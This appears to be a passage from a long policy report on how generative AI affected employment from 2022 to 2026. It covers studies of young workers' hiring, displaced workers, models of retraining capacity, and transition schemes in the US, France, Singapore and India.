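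But the limit favors researchers who started earlier. Somebody with ten papers from before July 2026 can submit all ten and three more, while a student who started later can submit only three. This may be fair if the older papers are better evidence of ability, and the difference will matter less over time. Until then, fair decisions will depend largely on how well committees test understanding, which takes more time than counting papers.

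Of these responses, only the Flash developers' move to other tools has outcome data with a comparison group, and those developers moved individually, not as part of an organised scheme. The evidence for students' support groups and open models consists of participants' accounts. The theorists' rules are too new to have even those accounts, although STOC could learn from its experiment by checking whether the videos predict which papers reviewers later find to be wrong or poorly understood.

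## 2022–2026: generative AI and the workers affected so far

Translators and language researchers felt the effects of generative AI early, but they are a small part of the workforce. Four years after OpenAI released ChatGPT, AI has not put large numbers of Americans out of work. Unemployment stood at 4 percent in November 2026, although employers cut 6,000 jobs that month when economists had expected them to add 90,000, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). Most of the harm so far seems to have fallen on people in their early twenties, who are finding it harder to enter the occupations most exposed to AI. Some older workers have also lost jobs and been slow to find new ones. Economists disagree about how much of this harm is due to AI.

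### What the layoff counts measure

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find jobs, tracks American employers' announced job cuts and the reasons given for them. Employers cited AI for 38,579 cuts in May 2026, 1,265 in October and 20,992 in November. The total for January through November was 142,393, about a fifth of all announced cuts, according to 中财网's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese financial news brief. By comparison, American employers laid off or discharged 1.8 million people in December 2025 alone. Announced cuts for all reasons were 41 percent lower than in the same months of 2025, according to Blumenfeld's *Challenger Report* (2026).

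The AI figure may be too high, because it relies on what employers choose to say. DG Trésor, the French Treasury, notes that firms sometimes use AI as a cover for redundancies they make for other reasons. Andy Challenger, an executive at the outplacement firm, has pointed out that a company may also cut jobs to pay for AI, whether or not AI can do the work.

An announced job cut does not always mean layoffs. In November, the household-goods maker Procter & Gamble said it would reduce its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030. If 5 percent of those workers left each year and the company replaced none of them, the workforce would shrink by about 19 percent in four years, so attrition could achieve most of a 20 percent cut.

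The count also misses hiring freezes and unfilled vacancies, which companies don't announce, as Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. Economists at the bank Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. They think AI is holding back employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and some technology jobs, and in June they estimated a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in affected industries. They also estimate that construction employment linked to data centres is 319,000 jobs above its normal trend. Those jobs raise total employment, but few graphic designers can take a job as an electrician, and the construction work ends when the data centre is built.

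Low layoff counts in a growing economy may not last. Goldman's Joseph Briggs found that companies have historically saved automation layoffs for downturns (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). Similarly, hand compositors' worst years with the Linotype coincided with the depression of the 1890s.

### Fewer young people in exposed occupations

Payroll records can show the jobs that employers never filled. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen use records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. Their sample covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month, at firms that were in the data continuously from January 2021 to June 2026. They sort occupations into five groups by AI exposure. They found no economy-wide displacement, since employment between November 2022 and June 2026 rose by about 6 percent in the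 whole sample and about 4 percent in the most exposed group.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment has fallen by about 11 percent since 2022 in the two most exposed groups, which include software development and customer service, and grown by about 10 percent in the other three. Employment of these young workers in the two most exposed groups is therefore about 19 percent lower than it would be if it had grown at the same rate as in the other three. This gap was 15 percent in July 2025. Among workers aged 35 to 49, employment in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10 percent.

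Employers made this change by cutting entry-level hiring rather than by dismissing people. Since 2022, the rate at which young workers leave or lose their jobs has fallen at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed ones. Most of the people affected therefore missed out on being hired rather than losing a job they already had.

The economists also looked at how people use Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Young workers' employment fell in occupations where people mainly used Claude to do tasks for them, but did not fall in the same way where people mainly used it to help with their own work. Among workers over 40, this second kind of use was associated with slightly faster job growth. This is the paper's most direct evidence that AI is involved, although Claude users may not be typical of their occupations.

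### Other explanations for the gap

Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as early indicators, not estimates of what AI caused. Occupations exposed to AI are mostly office jobs that employ many graduates, so anything else that hurt such jobs after 2022 would produce a similar gap between more and less exposed occupations. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halves the decline in the most exposed group relative to the least exposed, from 18 percentage points to 9, and the smaller figure is only weakly significant. That adjustment may remove part of AI's effect, because AI is best at reproducing the written knowledge that universities teach. If AI is the cause, its true effect could lie anywhere between the two figures.

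The gap is also much smaller in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. The table compares how young workers' employment changed in the most and least exposed occupations, with the difference in percentage points. A negative number means the most exposed occupations did worse, and a positive number means they did better.

| Sector | ADP payrolls | Government survey |
|---|---|---|
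| All sectors, 2022 to 2024 | −13.2 | −2.2 |
| Professional, information and financial services | −23.1 | −21.3 |
| Education, health and public administration | −7.4 | +24.5 |

The two sources agree closely about the kinds of firm where people expect AI to matter most. Elsewhere they disagree, partly because the Census Bureau changed how it weights its survey. But ADP's sample is mostly larger firms, and some young people may have found AI-exposed jobs at small ones, so the 19 percent figure is probably too high for the economy as a whole.

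Timing is a more serious problem for anyone who blames ChatGPT. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) used monthly records of unemployment insurance claims to estimate the risk of unemployment in each broad occupation. In exposed occupations, the risk began to rise in early 2022, months before ChatGPT came out, and levelled off afterwards. It closely followed US interest rates, which the central bank began raising in March 2022. Once the researchers accounted for interest rates, the launch of ChatGPT explained almost nothing more. In 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles, they also found that graduates from 2021 onwards entered exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier classes, a decline that again started before ChatGPT.

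Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that some of the decline began earlier. Exposed occupations boomed during the pandemic, when people could do office work from home, but by November 2022 they had fallen back to roughly their 2018–2019 position relative to other occupations. Young workers' employment in them then fell by about another 17 points, and the gap was still widening in 2026, long after interest rates had peaked. Adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates made almost no difference, although their measure of sensitivity comes from years before 2020 and may not capture how the 2022 rate increases affected office work.

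The two studies also cover different people. A graduate who has never had a job usually cannot claim unemployment insurance, so the claims records would miss most of the people in the ADP gap. The LinkedIn records do include graduates, but they stop at the end of 2024. Higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic boom probably explain much of the weakness in 2022 and 2023, but they are a poor explanation for a gap that grew from 15 to 19 percent between mid-2025 and mid-2026.

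Young workers also fell behind experienced workers in downturns before generative AI. Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, applied the same measure to industries after the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09. In the industries that are now exposed to AI, young workers fell behind by about 15 percent after the first recession and 18 percent after the second, compared with 16 percent recently. Older workers in these industries also lost jobs in those recessions, but their employment has recently held steady or grown slightly, which looks less like an ordinary slump.

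Studies comparing firms that adopted AI with firms that did not have produced conflicting results. AI World summarises a study by Lichtinger and Hosseini Maasoum of 62 million workers at 285,000 American firms. Junior hiring slowed sharply from early 2023 at firms that had advertised for staff to introduce AI, while senior employment there kept growing. Meng and Chen cite two studies with contrary findings. One found that the decline in early-career jobs in Denmark was not linked to AI adoption. The other found that firms that adopted GitHub Copilot, an AI programming assistant, tended to hire more entry-level software engineers. Firms choose whether to adopt AI, so adopters may have been growing or shrinking for other reasons.

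### Why graduate unemployment has not jumped

If employers are closing junior posts, unemployment among new graduates might rise. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for such a rise in June, July and August 2026, using a monthly government household survey. They studied people aged 22 to 25 with a bachelor's degree who were no longer enrolled in education. Summer matters because this group's unemployment rate is always nearly two percentage points higher then, as new graduates look for work.

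They found no unusual increase in summer 2026 compared with earlier summers, and no significant rise compared with older graduates or with young people who had no degree. Counting graduates who wanted a job but were not actively looking for one added almost two percentage points to the unemployment rate, but this wider rate had not risen significantly either.

This result is compatible with the ADP gap, because a graduate who cannot get a junior programming job and works in a café instead still counts as employed. Young women likewise found other, slightly worse-paid work when dial telephones replaced operators. Fairlie and Wu also compare 2026 mainly with the previous four years. If employers had been closing junior posts since 2023, the baseline years would already include some of the damage.

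Still, their finding is reassuring about the scale of the problem. Most of the young people shut out of exposed occupations have found other work or stayed in education, and predictions of mass graduate unemployment in 2026 were wrong.

Several other studies have found no clear fall in employment in exposed occupations generally. In *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* (2026), Meng and Chen ask how large a fall those studies could have missed. American workers spent only 4.1 to 6.3 percent of their hours using generative AI between late 2024 and mid-2026. Each hour of use saved them a little over 20 minutes on average.

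Suppose people in one occupation use AI for 10 percent of their working time, and this saves 3.6 percent of their total working time. If employers turned all the saved time into job cuts, employment would fall by about 3.6 percent. In one of the comparisons that Meng and Chen re-estimated, the data could rule out only falls of more than about 3.9 percent. The study's finding of "no effect" is therefore consistent both with employers cutting no jobs and with their cutting as many as the saved time allowed. The calculation assumes that people in more exposed occupations use AI for proportionately more of their time, which nobody has measured well.

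### Fewer hires and fewer departures in France

French employers seem to have adjusted in much the same way as American ones, although France has stronger protection against dismissal. In *Generative AI*, published by France's central bank in October 2026, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found that permanent hires of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations than in others since the end of 2022. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the drop at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. But contract terminations also fell, and total employment did not differ significantly between firms that reported heavy use of AI and other firms.

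Suppose firms employ 1,000 people in an occupation, lose 200 of them each year and hire 200 replacements. If only 150 leave and the firms hire only 150, employment stays at 1,000, but 50 fewer newcomers enter the occupation each year. Total employment doesn't show this drop in hiring, and people already in the occupation may even feel safer than before.

The fall in departures makes the cause harder to identify. Employers may need fewer replacements because people keep their jobs when few others are on offer, which can happen in any weak labour market. A weak market does not explain why hiring fell more in exposed occupations. Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026), which reports a 28 percent fall in junior hiring in office occupations, notes that jobs people can do from home are also easier to automate. Remote work may also discourage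 firms from hiring beginners, who are harder to teach at a distance, and Fairlie and Wu found some sign that remote work was linked to graduate unemployment in 2026.

French firms expect larger effects. Genre and Parpais report that in a central bank survey in early 2026, two-thirds of firms with 20 or more employees already used generative AI. The surveyed firms expected it to reduce employment moderately over the next three years.

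### Junior posts as training

Junior posts are also how most professions train their senior staff. Meng and Chen point out that employers use them to find out who is good, teach the firm's methods and build a pool of people to promote. Much of what experienced workers know is hard to write down, such as which client's figures to distrust or when a program that passes its tests will still fail. They learned it by doing simpler work under someone who already knew it.

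That simpler work paid for the teaching. A trainee accountant who reconciles statements earns the firm some money while she learns. If AI reconciles them instead, the firm still pays her salary and a senior colleague still spends time teaching her, but she brings in less. Hiring her is then mostly an investment, which the firm loses if a rival hires her.

Cuts to junior hiring take years to reduce the number of senior staff. Suppose a profession has 100 seniors, of whom 5 percent leave each year. It hires ten juniors a year, and half of them become seniors five years later, replacing those who leave. If the profession halves its junior hiring, the number of seniors stays at 100 for five years, then falls to about 80 over the next ten. Juniors hired at that point would need another five years to become seniors.

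Cutting junior posts may matter less if AI also reduces the need for senior staff or helps beginners do advanced work sooner. Both could happen, but AI has improved so quickly that a fifteen-year projection is little more than a guess. An employer who cuts junior posts now is betting on at least one of these outcomes. Translation has already lost most of the simple jobs that beginners used to learn on.

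Students are responding before they reach the job market. *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports Goldman's finding that they are increasingly choosing subjects that lead to less exposed occupations with stronger growth. A fall in computer science enrolment would reflect what eighteen-year-olds expect of programming jobs, which depends partly on the news, so it would not measure how many jobs have disappeared. It would not reduce the number of new graduates looking for such jobs until about four years later. Fewer graduates would then ease competition for the remaining junior posts if demand stays low, or cause a shortage if demand recovers.

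### Older workers who lose their jobs

Experienced workers have mostly kept their jobs, but those who lose them do worse than younger people who lose theirs. Goldman's Pierfrancesco Mei found that people who had lost jobs in AI-exposed occupations since 2025 took about a month longer to find work than other displaced workers and were about 10 percentage points more likely to be unemployed a year later. According to Lichtenberg, those aged 35 or over took five weeks longer than other displaced workers to return to full-time work, while those under 35 took three weeks longer. The younger group also held fewer temporary jobs before returning to full-time work.

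Mei found similar delays in records going back to 1979 for people who lost jobs to earlier technologies. Over ten years, the younger, college-educated and urban workers among them lost about half as much in earnings as the others. The new figures are early, and they include everyone who lost a job in an exposed occupation, even a designer whose advertising agency went bankrupt for reasons unrelated to AI. But as Braxton and Taska found for earlier software, a change in what employers want can make a layoff more costly even if it did not cause the layoff.

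Age also matters for displaced workers in general. Among Americans who lost long-held jobs from 2023 through 2025, 72.9 percent of those aged 25 to 54 were working again by January 2026, compared with 57.3 percent of those aged 55 to 64 and 38.6 percent of those 65 and over. Some of the oldest presumably chose to retire. Among those who lost long-held full-time jobs and found new full-time work, only about 49 percent earned as much as before, down from about 62 percent in the previous survey.

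### Where people move, and who can least afford to

Workers who leave an exposed occupation do not always move to a safer one. Song, Brand and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Accelerated Occupational Decline and the Mobility Trap*, used government surveys to follow American workers in declining occupations with high AI exposure. These workers changed occupation more often than others, but they were 5.2 times as likely to move into another declining occupation as into a growing one. Nearly 70 percent moved downwards or sideways.

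This is probably because people move to jobs that use skills they already have. A payroll clerk, for example, has the skills to work as a billing clerk, but the same software can do much of both jobs. Moves between similar jobs usually protect pay, as Gathmann and Schönberg found in Germany, but they help less when one technology affects a whole group of related occupations.

The 70 percent figure may be less bad than it sounds, because workers can move sideways without losing pay. The study's AI period also starts in 2018, well before ChatGPT, so the results partly reflect the long decline of clerical work. Retraining may lead to better moves, since job-centre trainees from exposed occupations seem to have gained most when they moved to less exposed ones.

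AI exposure alone is a poor guide to who would suffer most from a layoff. A software developer and a secretary may both have highly exposed jobs, but the developer is more likely to have savings and to live in a city with many employers. Sam Manning and Tomás Aguirre therefore built an index of adaptive capacity in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (2026). The index estimates how well the people in each occupation could cope with losing their jobs, based on their easily accessible savings, their age, how well their skills transfer to other occupations, and how densely populated their areas are.

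Savings let displaced workers wait for a suitable job instead of taking the first offer. Transferable skills widen their choice of jobs, and a large local labour market gives them more vacancies to apply for without moving. Younger workers have more years in which to recover the cost of retraining.

Most workers in highly exposed occupations scored fairly well on adaptive capacity. But about 6.1 million Americans, most of them women, worked in occupations that combined high exposure with low adaptive capacity, mainly clerical and administrative jobs. The index describes the average worker in an occupation, so it will be inaccurate for a secretary with large savings or a developer with none. It also does not predict who will lose a job. The young people whom employers have stopped hiring would score well on age, but they often have little money and few skills they can prove. A community could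 use the index to decide where to prepare help first, but it would still need to watch local hiring.

### Data that could settle the dispute

The American studies disagree partly because each of their data sources has gaps. ADP's payroll records include age and occupation but cover only its own clients. The government's household surveys are nationally representative but include too few young people in each occupation to give precise estimates. Brynjolfsson and colleagues would like frequent records of every job in the country, with each worker's age and occupation. Such records would show whether young people missing from large firms have found similar work at small ones.

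Even complete employment records would not show why an employer stopped hiring. To find out, Meng and Chen want each employer's records of whom it recruited, which departing workers it replaced and whose contracts it ended, linked to its use of AI before those decisions. Researchers could then compare firms that introduced AI with similar firms that had not, but that faced the same interest rates and had just as many people working from home. If the firms that introduced AI cut junior hiring much more, AI would be the most likely cause.

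A third gap is that exposure scores do not measure how much people actually use AI. In their work on the studies that found no effect, Meng and Chen recommend that researchers publish the hours of AI use in each occupation alongside changes in employment. Steady employment among bookkeepers who used AI for 20 percent of their time would be much better evidence against displacement than steady employment among bookkeepers who had barely tried it.

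## 2025–2026: transition schemes for AI and the limits on their capacity

In the American occupations most exposed to AI, employers have so far cut hiring more than they have dismissed people. If layoffs come quickly, there may not be enough courses, advice and suitable vacancies for all the workers who need them at the same time. Levy Yeyati (2026) modelled this shortage in *Too fast to adjust*. In his main comparison, 8 percent of displaced workers leave the labour force for good if automation spreads over about fifteen years, and 26 percent do if the same amount of automation arrives in about four.

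### Why a longer queue moves more slowly

The model treats the way back to work as a queue. The number of displaced workers who reach a new job in a year is:

M = Z(1 − e^(−ρU/Z))

Here U is the number of displaced workers still retraining or looking for work, and Z is the most people the system can move into new jobs in a year. Z is limited by the supply of instructors, course places, careers advice and help with moving. ρ (rho) is the yearly rate at which each person would finish if the system were not crowded, and e is about 2.718.

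Suppose a region can move at most 1,000 people a year into new work (Z = 1, counting in thousands) and ρ is 0.5. With 1,000 people in the queue, about 393 finish per year, a rate of 0.39 per person. With 4,000 in the queue, about 865 finish per year, but the rate per person falls to 0.22, and the average wait rises from about two and a half years to more than four and a half.

In the model, workers in the queue occasionally get the chance to leave for disability benefit or early retirement, and they take it if it is worth more to them than staying. Staying is worth less when the queue is longer, because a new job is further off, and when thousands of retrained workers enter the same growing industries at once and push down wages there.

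### What faster adoption costs

Levy Yeyati assumes that AI will eventually take over 35 percent of current work, and that employers have already adopted a tenth of this. Adopting the rest displaces 315 of every 1,000 workers on both the slow and fast paths he models. On the slow path, adoption takes 14.6 years to go from 10 to 90 percent, and displacement peaks at 2.6 percent of the workforce a year. He sets the transition system's capacity equal to that peak. On the fast path, the same rise in adoption takes 4.4 years, and displacement peaks at 8.75 percent a year, more than three times the system's capacity.

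Out of 1,000 workers, about 25 leave the labour force for good if adoption is slow and about 82 if it is fast. Levy Yeyati adjusted the model to match a January 2024 survey of displaced Americans, so the increase is a prediction but the first figure is not. Halving the capacity does almost as much harm as faster adoption, since 24 percent of displaced workers then leave even if adoption is slow. With half the capacity and fast adoption, 45 percent leave.

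Fast adoption also benefits the economy by raising productivity sooner. Levy Yeyati calculates that the remaining productivity gain would have to be 12 percent to make up for the harm if only output counts. It would have to be 7.2 percent if the time of people who have stopped working is worth 58 percent of the earnings they give up, a value he takes from an experiment with job applicants.

He compares these thresholds with two scenarios based on work by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, in which the gain is about 4.1 or 9.4 percent. At the 7.2 percent threshold, fast adoption is worthwhile only in the second scenario. Doubling the capacity lowers the threshold to 3.4 percent, which makes fast adoption worthwhile in both.

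Employers have little reason to consider the queue. In the model, a layoff at the peak of the slow path costs society the equivalent of 1.22 years of average earnings through the displaced worker's own transition, and another 1.29 years through its effect on everyone else in the queue. Generous severance pay might cover the first cost, but no employer pays the second. Five years later, when the queue is shorter, the second cost falls to 0.46 years.

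### How far to trust the model

The greatest weakness is that nobody has measured the capacity. Levy Yeyati's main assumption about capacity amounts to roughly 4.5 million people a year in an American labour force of about 170 million. Federally funded programmes trained only 37,119 displaced workers in the 2024 programme year. The true capacity is much larger, because most people find a job without taking a course, but how much larger is unknown. The exact formula matters less, since a different one with the same ceiling raises the required gain only from 7.2 to 7.4 percent.

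The required gain rises from 3.8 percent if AI eventually takes over 25 percent of current work to 9.9 percent if it takes over 45 percent.

Levy Yeyati also counts every job's worth of automated work as a displaced worker. If 5 percent of a workforce leaves each year, employers could absorb the slow path's peak of 2.6 percent through attrition, but not 8.75 percent. The model therefore probably overstates layoffs under slow adoption, and it leaves out beginners who never get hired.

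Its assumption of smooth adoption probably errs in the other direction. AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* cites research suggesting that up to 90 percent of automation-related job losses happen in the first year of a recession. A queue would then form suddenly, just as employers stopped hiring, so even slow adoption could overload the system for a year or two.

### The case for slowing automation

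If harm comes from adopting AI too quickly, a government could slow adoption. Levy Yeyati considers his work closest to that of the economists Martin Beraja and Nathan Zorzi, who showed in *Inefficient Automation* (2025) that firms can automate too fast when displaced workers are slow to find new work and cannot borrow to support themselves in the meantime.

Beraja and Zorzi's argument depends on when the costs and gains of automation arrive. Suppose a machine costs a worker $10,000 this year and brings in $13,000 in five years. A firm that can borrow at 4 percent values the later sum at about $10,700 today, so it buys the machine. A displaced worker who cannot get a loan needs the money now for rent. If he discounts the future at 10 percent a year, the $13,000 is worth only about $8,100 to him today, even if he will receive all of it. Beraja and Zorzi conclude that a government that cannot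 give such workers enough support should tax automation while the workers move to new jobs. Lehr and Restrepo reached a similar conclusion about routine jobs.

However, delay also reduces output. After five years, about 94 percent of the remaining productivity gain has arrived on Levy Yeyati's fast path, but only 26 percent on his slow path. If the full gain is 9.4 percent, productivity is then about 6 percent lower on the slow path. Some of the lost output would have paid for medical care or support for displaced workers.

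A tax would also be hard to apply. The same AI subscription may replace one firm's clerk and help another firm's clerk do more. A tax in one country also gives firms a reason to move the work abroad, as Ricardo warned. In Masters of Scale's *A bipartisan fight for workers in the age of AI*, Gina Raimondo, a former US commerce secretary, argues against slowing AI development. She now runs an organisation that tries to help workers adapt.

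Expanding the capacity to help people would make fast adoption less harmful while preserving its gains. In Levy Yeyati's model, increasing capacity by 5 percent a year lowers the required productivity gain from 7.2 to 6.5 percent. This improvement is modest, which suggests that small yearly increases cannot make up for having too little capacity at the start.

### What the US government pays for

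The American government has mostly added AI to programmes it already had. In August 2025 the Department of Labor encouraged states to spend existing training money on AI skills, and in February 2026 it published an 11-page guide to AI literacy. Neither is compulsory, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Workforce Development Programs at the Department of Labor* (2026). A job centre might use the guidance to teach a laid-off clerk to use AI tools, if that would improve her chances of getting or keeping a job. Such lessons are cheap to offer widely but do not create jobs.

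The Rapid Reskill grants, which the Department announced in June 2026, go further. They pay for careers advice and training for displaced workers under an existing law. Similar grants used to go to places that could show a particular event, such as a mass layoff. The Department now counts the economic change caused by AI as the event, so an organisation anywhere can apply without waiting for a factory or office to close. Trainees do not have to prove that they lost their jobs because of AI, and they do not have to move into AI-related work.

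This should speed up help, and it avoids arguments about why an employer cut a job. But a booming city qualifies as easily as a town that has just lost its call centre. If the Department has more applicants than money, it will still have to decide which places need help most.

The Department has also used a separate training fund to support industries it considers important, including the construction of AI infrastructure. Four of the first 14 recipients included AI-related industries among their targets. The Department and the National Science Foundation have proposed up to $224 million for as many as 56 regional centres for AI education and training, according to Digital Watch's *US agencies launch national AI workforce initiative*. That would be $4 million per centre.

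### RAISE US

The largest new private scheme is RAISE US, which Raimondo and Eric Holcomb, a former Republican governor of Indiana, launched on 25 June 2026. *OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic and others team up to get American workers ready* (Tolomia, 2026) reports commitments of more than $500 million and a target of $1 billion over several years. Backers include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic, the OpenAI Foundation and Bank of America. The first pilots are in Arkansas, Connecticut, Maryland and Utah, according to Semafor's *Raimondo launches AI project with backing of tech giants*.

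The organisation wants to find out how to persuade companies to retrain staff instead of laying them off. Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI join $500 million AI jobs push* (2026) reports that it will also test AI career coaching and short certificate courses. The Maryland Governor's Office plans to add a competitive fund for new ways to help people change careers, and support for displaced workers who want to start a business.

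Even $1 billion would retrain only a small share of workers in a large wave of layoffs. The average cost in Roodman and Massenkoff's review of American retraining was about $13,000 per place. At that cost, RAISE US could train about 77,000 people if it spent the whole sum on training. That is just over 2 percent of the 3.3 million Americans who lost long-held jobs from 2023 through 2025. RAISE US could do more with the money by showing governments which methods deserve public funding.

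RAISE US will measure success by whether workers get and keep stable, well-paid jobs, according to The Decoder. That is the right outcome to measure, but RAISE US would need a comparison group to show that a pilot caused it. It could create one by choosing participants by lottery whenever a pilot has more suitable applicants than places.

The companies that sell AI also have an interest in good results, because a successful scheme would weaken the case for taxing or slowing their products. RAISE US will have a policy lab that studies AI's effect on jobs and takes no corporate money. If the lab also evaluates the pilots, it should publish the failures too.

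### Bills and proposals

Several American proposals would provide aid automatically when unemployment rises, so Congress would not have to pass a law during a crisis. On 23 October 2026, Senator Ron Wyden and other Democrats introduced the Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act. The bill would set minimum standards for unemployment benefits and cover more kinds of workers, according to *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (Blake, 2026). Benefits could last 52 weeks once the unemployment rate reached 8.5 percent, compared with a usual maximum of 26 weeks now.

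Longer benefits could reduce the losses in Levy Yeyati's model. He cites evidence from the slump after 2007 that extended benefits kept some people in the labour force and had little effect on how quickly they found jobs. But a trigger based on the unemployment rate leaves out people who have stopped looking for work. If 14.5 million Americans in a labour force of 170 million are unemployed, the rate is 8.5 percent. If a million of them stop looking, the rate drops to 8 percent, though nobody has found a job. Britain's coalfields had low official unemployment for the same reason. A trigger that also counted working-age people who had recently left the labour force would be more likely to activate.

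An 8.5 percent unemployment threshold would also do little for workers when job losses are concentrated in a single occupation. With unemployment at 4 percent, hundreds of thousands of clerical workers could lose their jobs without bringing the rate close to 8.5 percent.

Windfall Trust's *Brief #14* summarises Anthropic's proposal to increase help for workers as unemployment rises. At about 5 percent unemployment, the government would introduce wage insurance, training grants and investment accounts that exposed workers could draw on while changing careers. At 10 percent, it would add longer unemployment benefits and help for particular industries. If unemployment passed its historical peaks, the government would need new ways to share income. The plan suits uncertain forecasts because the expensive measures begin only if they are needed. But several of the early measures also cost public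 money, and an AI company has reasons to prefer public spending to limits on its products.

*Resilient by Design* proposes extra unemployment benefit, retraining and wage insurance for people who lose their jobs to AI, and an income guarantee if large-scale unemployment lasts. The first three measures would require officials to decide who had lost a job because of AI, but employers' stated reasons do not reliably show this. A designer whose agency lost clients to AI and then closed in a recession might have to appeal for help while she still had rent to pay.

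Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026) notes that Trade Adjustment Assistance, which also based eligibility on the cause of a job loss, failed to reach many of the workers it was meant to help. The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* proposes supporting people who lose a job for any reason. This broader support costs more, but it saves the expense of investigating each layoff.

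In *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era* (2026), the economist Robert Litan sets out the details and costs of his proposal. Under any insurance of this kind, one technology could produce millions of claims in the same year, a problem car insurers rarely face. The fund would need large reserves or a government promise to cover the shortfall.

In *Solidarity Insurance for AI* (2026), the political scientist Hertel-Fernandez proposes that unions run unemployment benefits and retraining. Unions may know sooner than a government office which skills employers have stopped wanting, and Sweden's job security councils show that unions can help run such services. But few American workers belong to a union, so most unions would have to build the service from very little. Hertel-Fernandez also wants the scheme to strengthen the labour movement, so employers and many Republicans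 would probably oppose it.

### Union contracts on AI

Some unions have bargained for protection rather than wait for a law. Las Vegas hotel workers won contracts in late 2023 that require advance notice of new technology. If technology or AI eliminates a job, the worker receives $2,000 for each year of service, or $20,000 after ten years, and may be able to move to another department. The severance gives the hotel a reason to find the worker another job, though it is small compared with many years of saved wages.

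Under Hollywood writers' 2023 contract, a studio could not require a writer to use AI and had to disclose when it gave a writer AI-produced material. These terms dealt with control of the tools, so they resemble the printers' claim to the Linotype more than New York printers' later job guarantees. They protected a writer's pay and credit on a particular script, but they could not make a studio commission more scripts.

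Both unions bargained where employers needed their members' cooperation and a strike would have been expensive. A payroll clerk whose employer can buy the same service from another firm has much less bargaining power.

### Singapore and India

Singapore's Jobseeker Support scheme, which began in April 2025, pays people who have lost a job involuntarily up to 6,000 Singapore dollars over six months while they look for work, whether or not AI caused the job loss. At its launch, it was open only to people who had earned an average of 5,000 dollars a month or less. Recipients must show each month that they are applying for jobs, attending courses or getting careers advice.

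The second scheme pays citizens aged 40 or over to study full-time on selected courses. They receive half their previous average income, capped at 3,000 dollars a month, for up to 24 months. Someone who earned 5,000 dollars a month gets 2,500, while someone who earned 8,000 gets 3,000, or 37.5 percent, because of the cap. Sweden's study grant replaces more pay but lasts at most 44 weeks. Two years is long enough to qualify for a different profession, if the student can live on half pay.

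India has a different problem, because foreign companies employ so many people there to answer calls. Ravindran, Srividhya and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India*, estimate that a call-centre worker costs 8 to 20 rupees a minute, including overheads, and an AI voice service costs 4 to 9. They report that India's top IT firms added only 17 employees in total in the first nine months of the 2026 financial year. They recommend that firms and governments plan workers' next jobs before AI adoption accelerates. One example is training sanitation workers to operate the robots that now clean sewers.

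That example works because the sewers still need cleaning and the work becomes safer. A call centre that replaces 500 people with software may need only a few people to supervise it. The recommendation comes from researchers at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras and is not a government programme. The cost estimates rely largely on industry price guides and could change if AI companies raise their prices.

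The table compares Wyden's bill with schemes that have funding or a contract. The tests of success are suggestions based on methods researchers have used for earlier programmes.

| Scheme | Who pays | Who qualifies | What starts the help | A fair test | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US guidance on AI skills | Existing federal training money | Job-centre users who would benefit | A caseworker's decision | Similar job centres that do not teach AI skills | Voluntary |
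| Rapid Reskill grants | US government | Displaced workers in places that win a grant | A successful application | Eligible people who applied after places ran out | Funded under existing law |
| RAISE US | Companies and charities | Depends on the pilot | Entry to a pilot | Applicants who lose a lottery | Funded, pilots only |
| Wyden's bill | Unemployment insurance system | Unemployed people, including some not covered now | Job loss, with longer benefits at 8.5% unemployment | People whose benefits end just before the extension | Proposed |
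| Las Vegas contracts | Hotels | Union-covered workers | Job loss due to technology | Similar hotels without the clause | Binding contract |
| Singapore Jobseeker Support | Government | Lower and middle earners | Involuntary job loss | People just above the earnings limit | Funded |
| Singapore training allowance | Government | Citizens aged 40 or over | Enrolment on a selected course | People just under 40 | Funded |

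### Acting now or waiting for clearer evidence

Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* (2026) argues that uncertainty about the speed and size of AI job losses does not justify delay. Levy Yeyati's queue supports this, because a government cannot train instructors or win employers' trust in the month that layoffs begin. Late preparation also hampered the American programme for aerospace engineers and Sweden's study grant.

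Waiting has advantages too. In a 2024 essay for the Economic Innovation Group, the economist Jason Furman argued that governments should base policy on recent and current conditions at work rather than on forecasts. AI has made that advice more relevant, because a two-year course could train people for work that software does by the time they graduate. A government that had acted on the predictions of mass graduate unemployment in 2026 might have spent heavily on the wrong people.

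Former senator Phil Gramm and his co-author Michael Solon object to any new programmes, arguing that earlier efforts did little for workers in transition, raised costs for society and could leave millions idle. Their criticism fits the average retraining course much better than wage insurance or the best sector programmes. The record is a reason to choose programmes carefully and to test new ones before expanding them.

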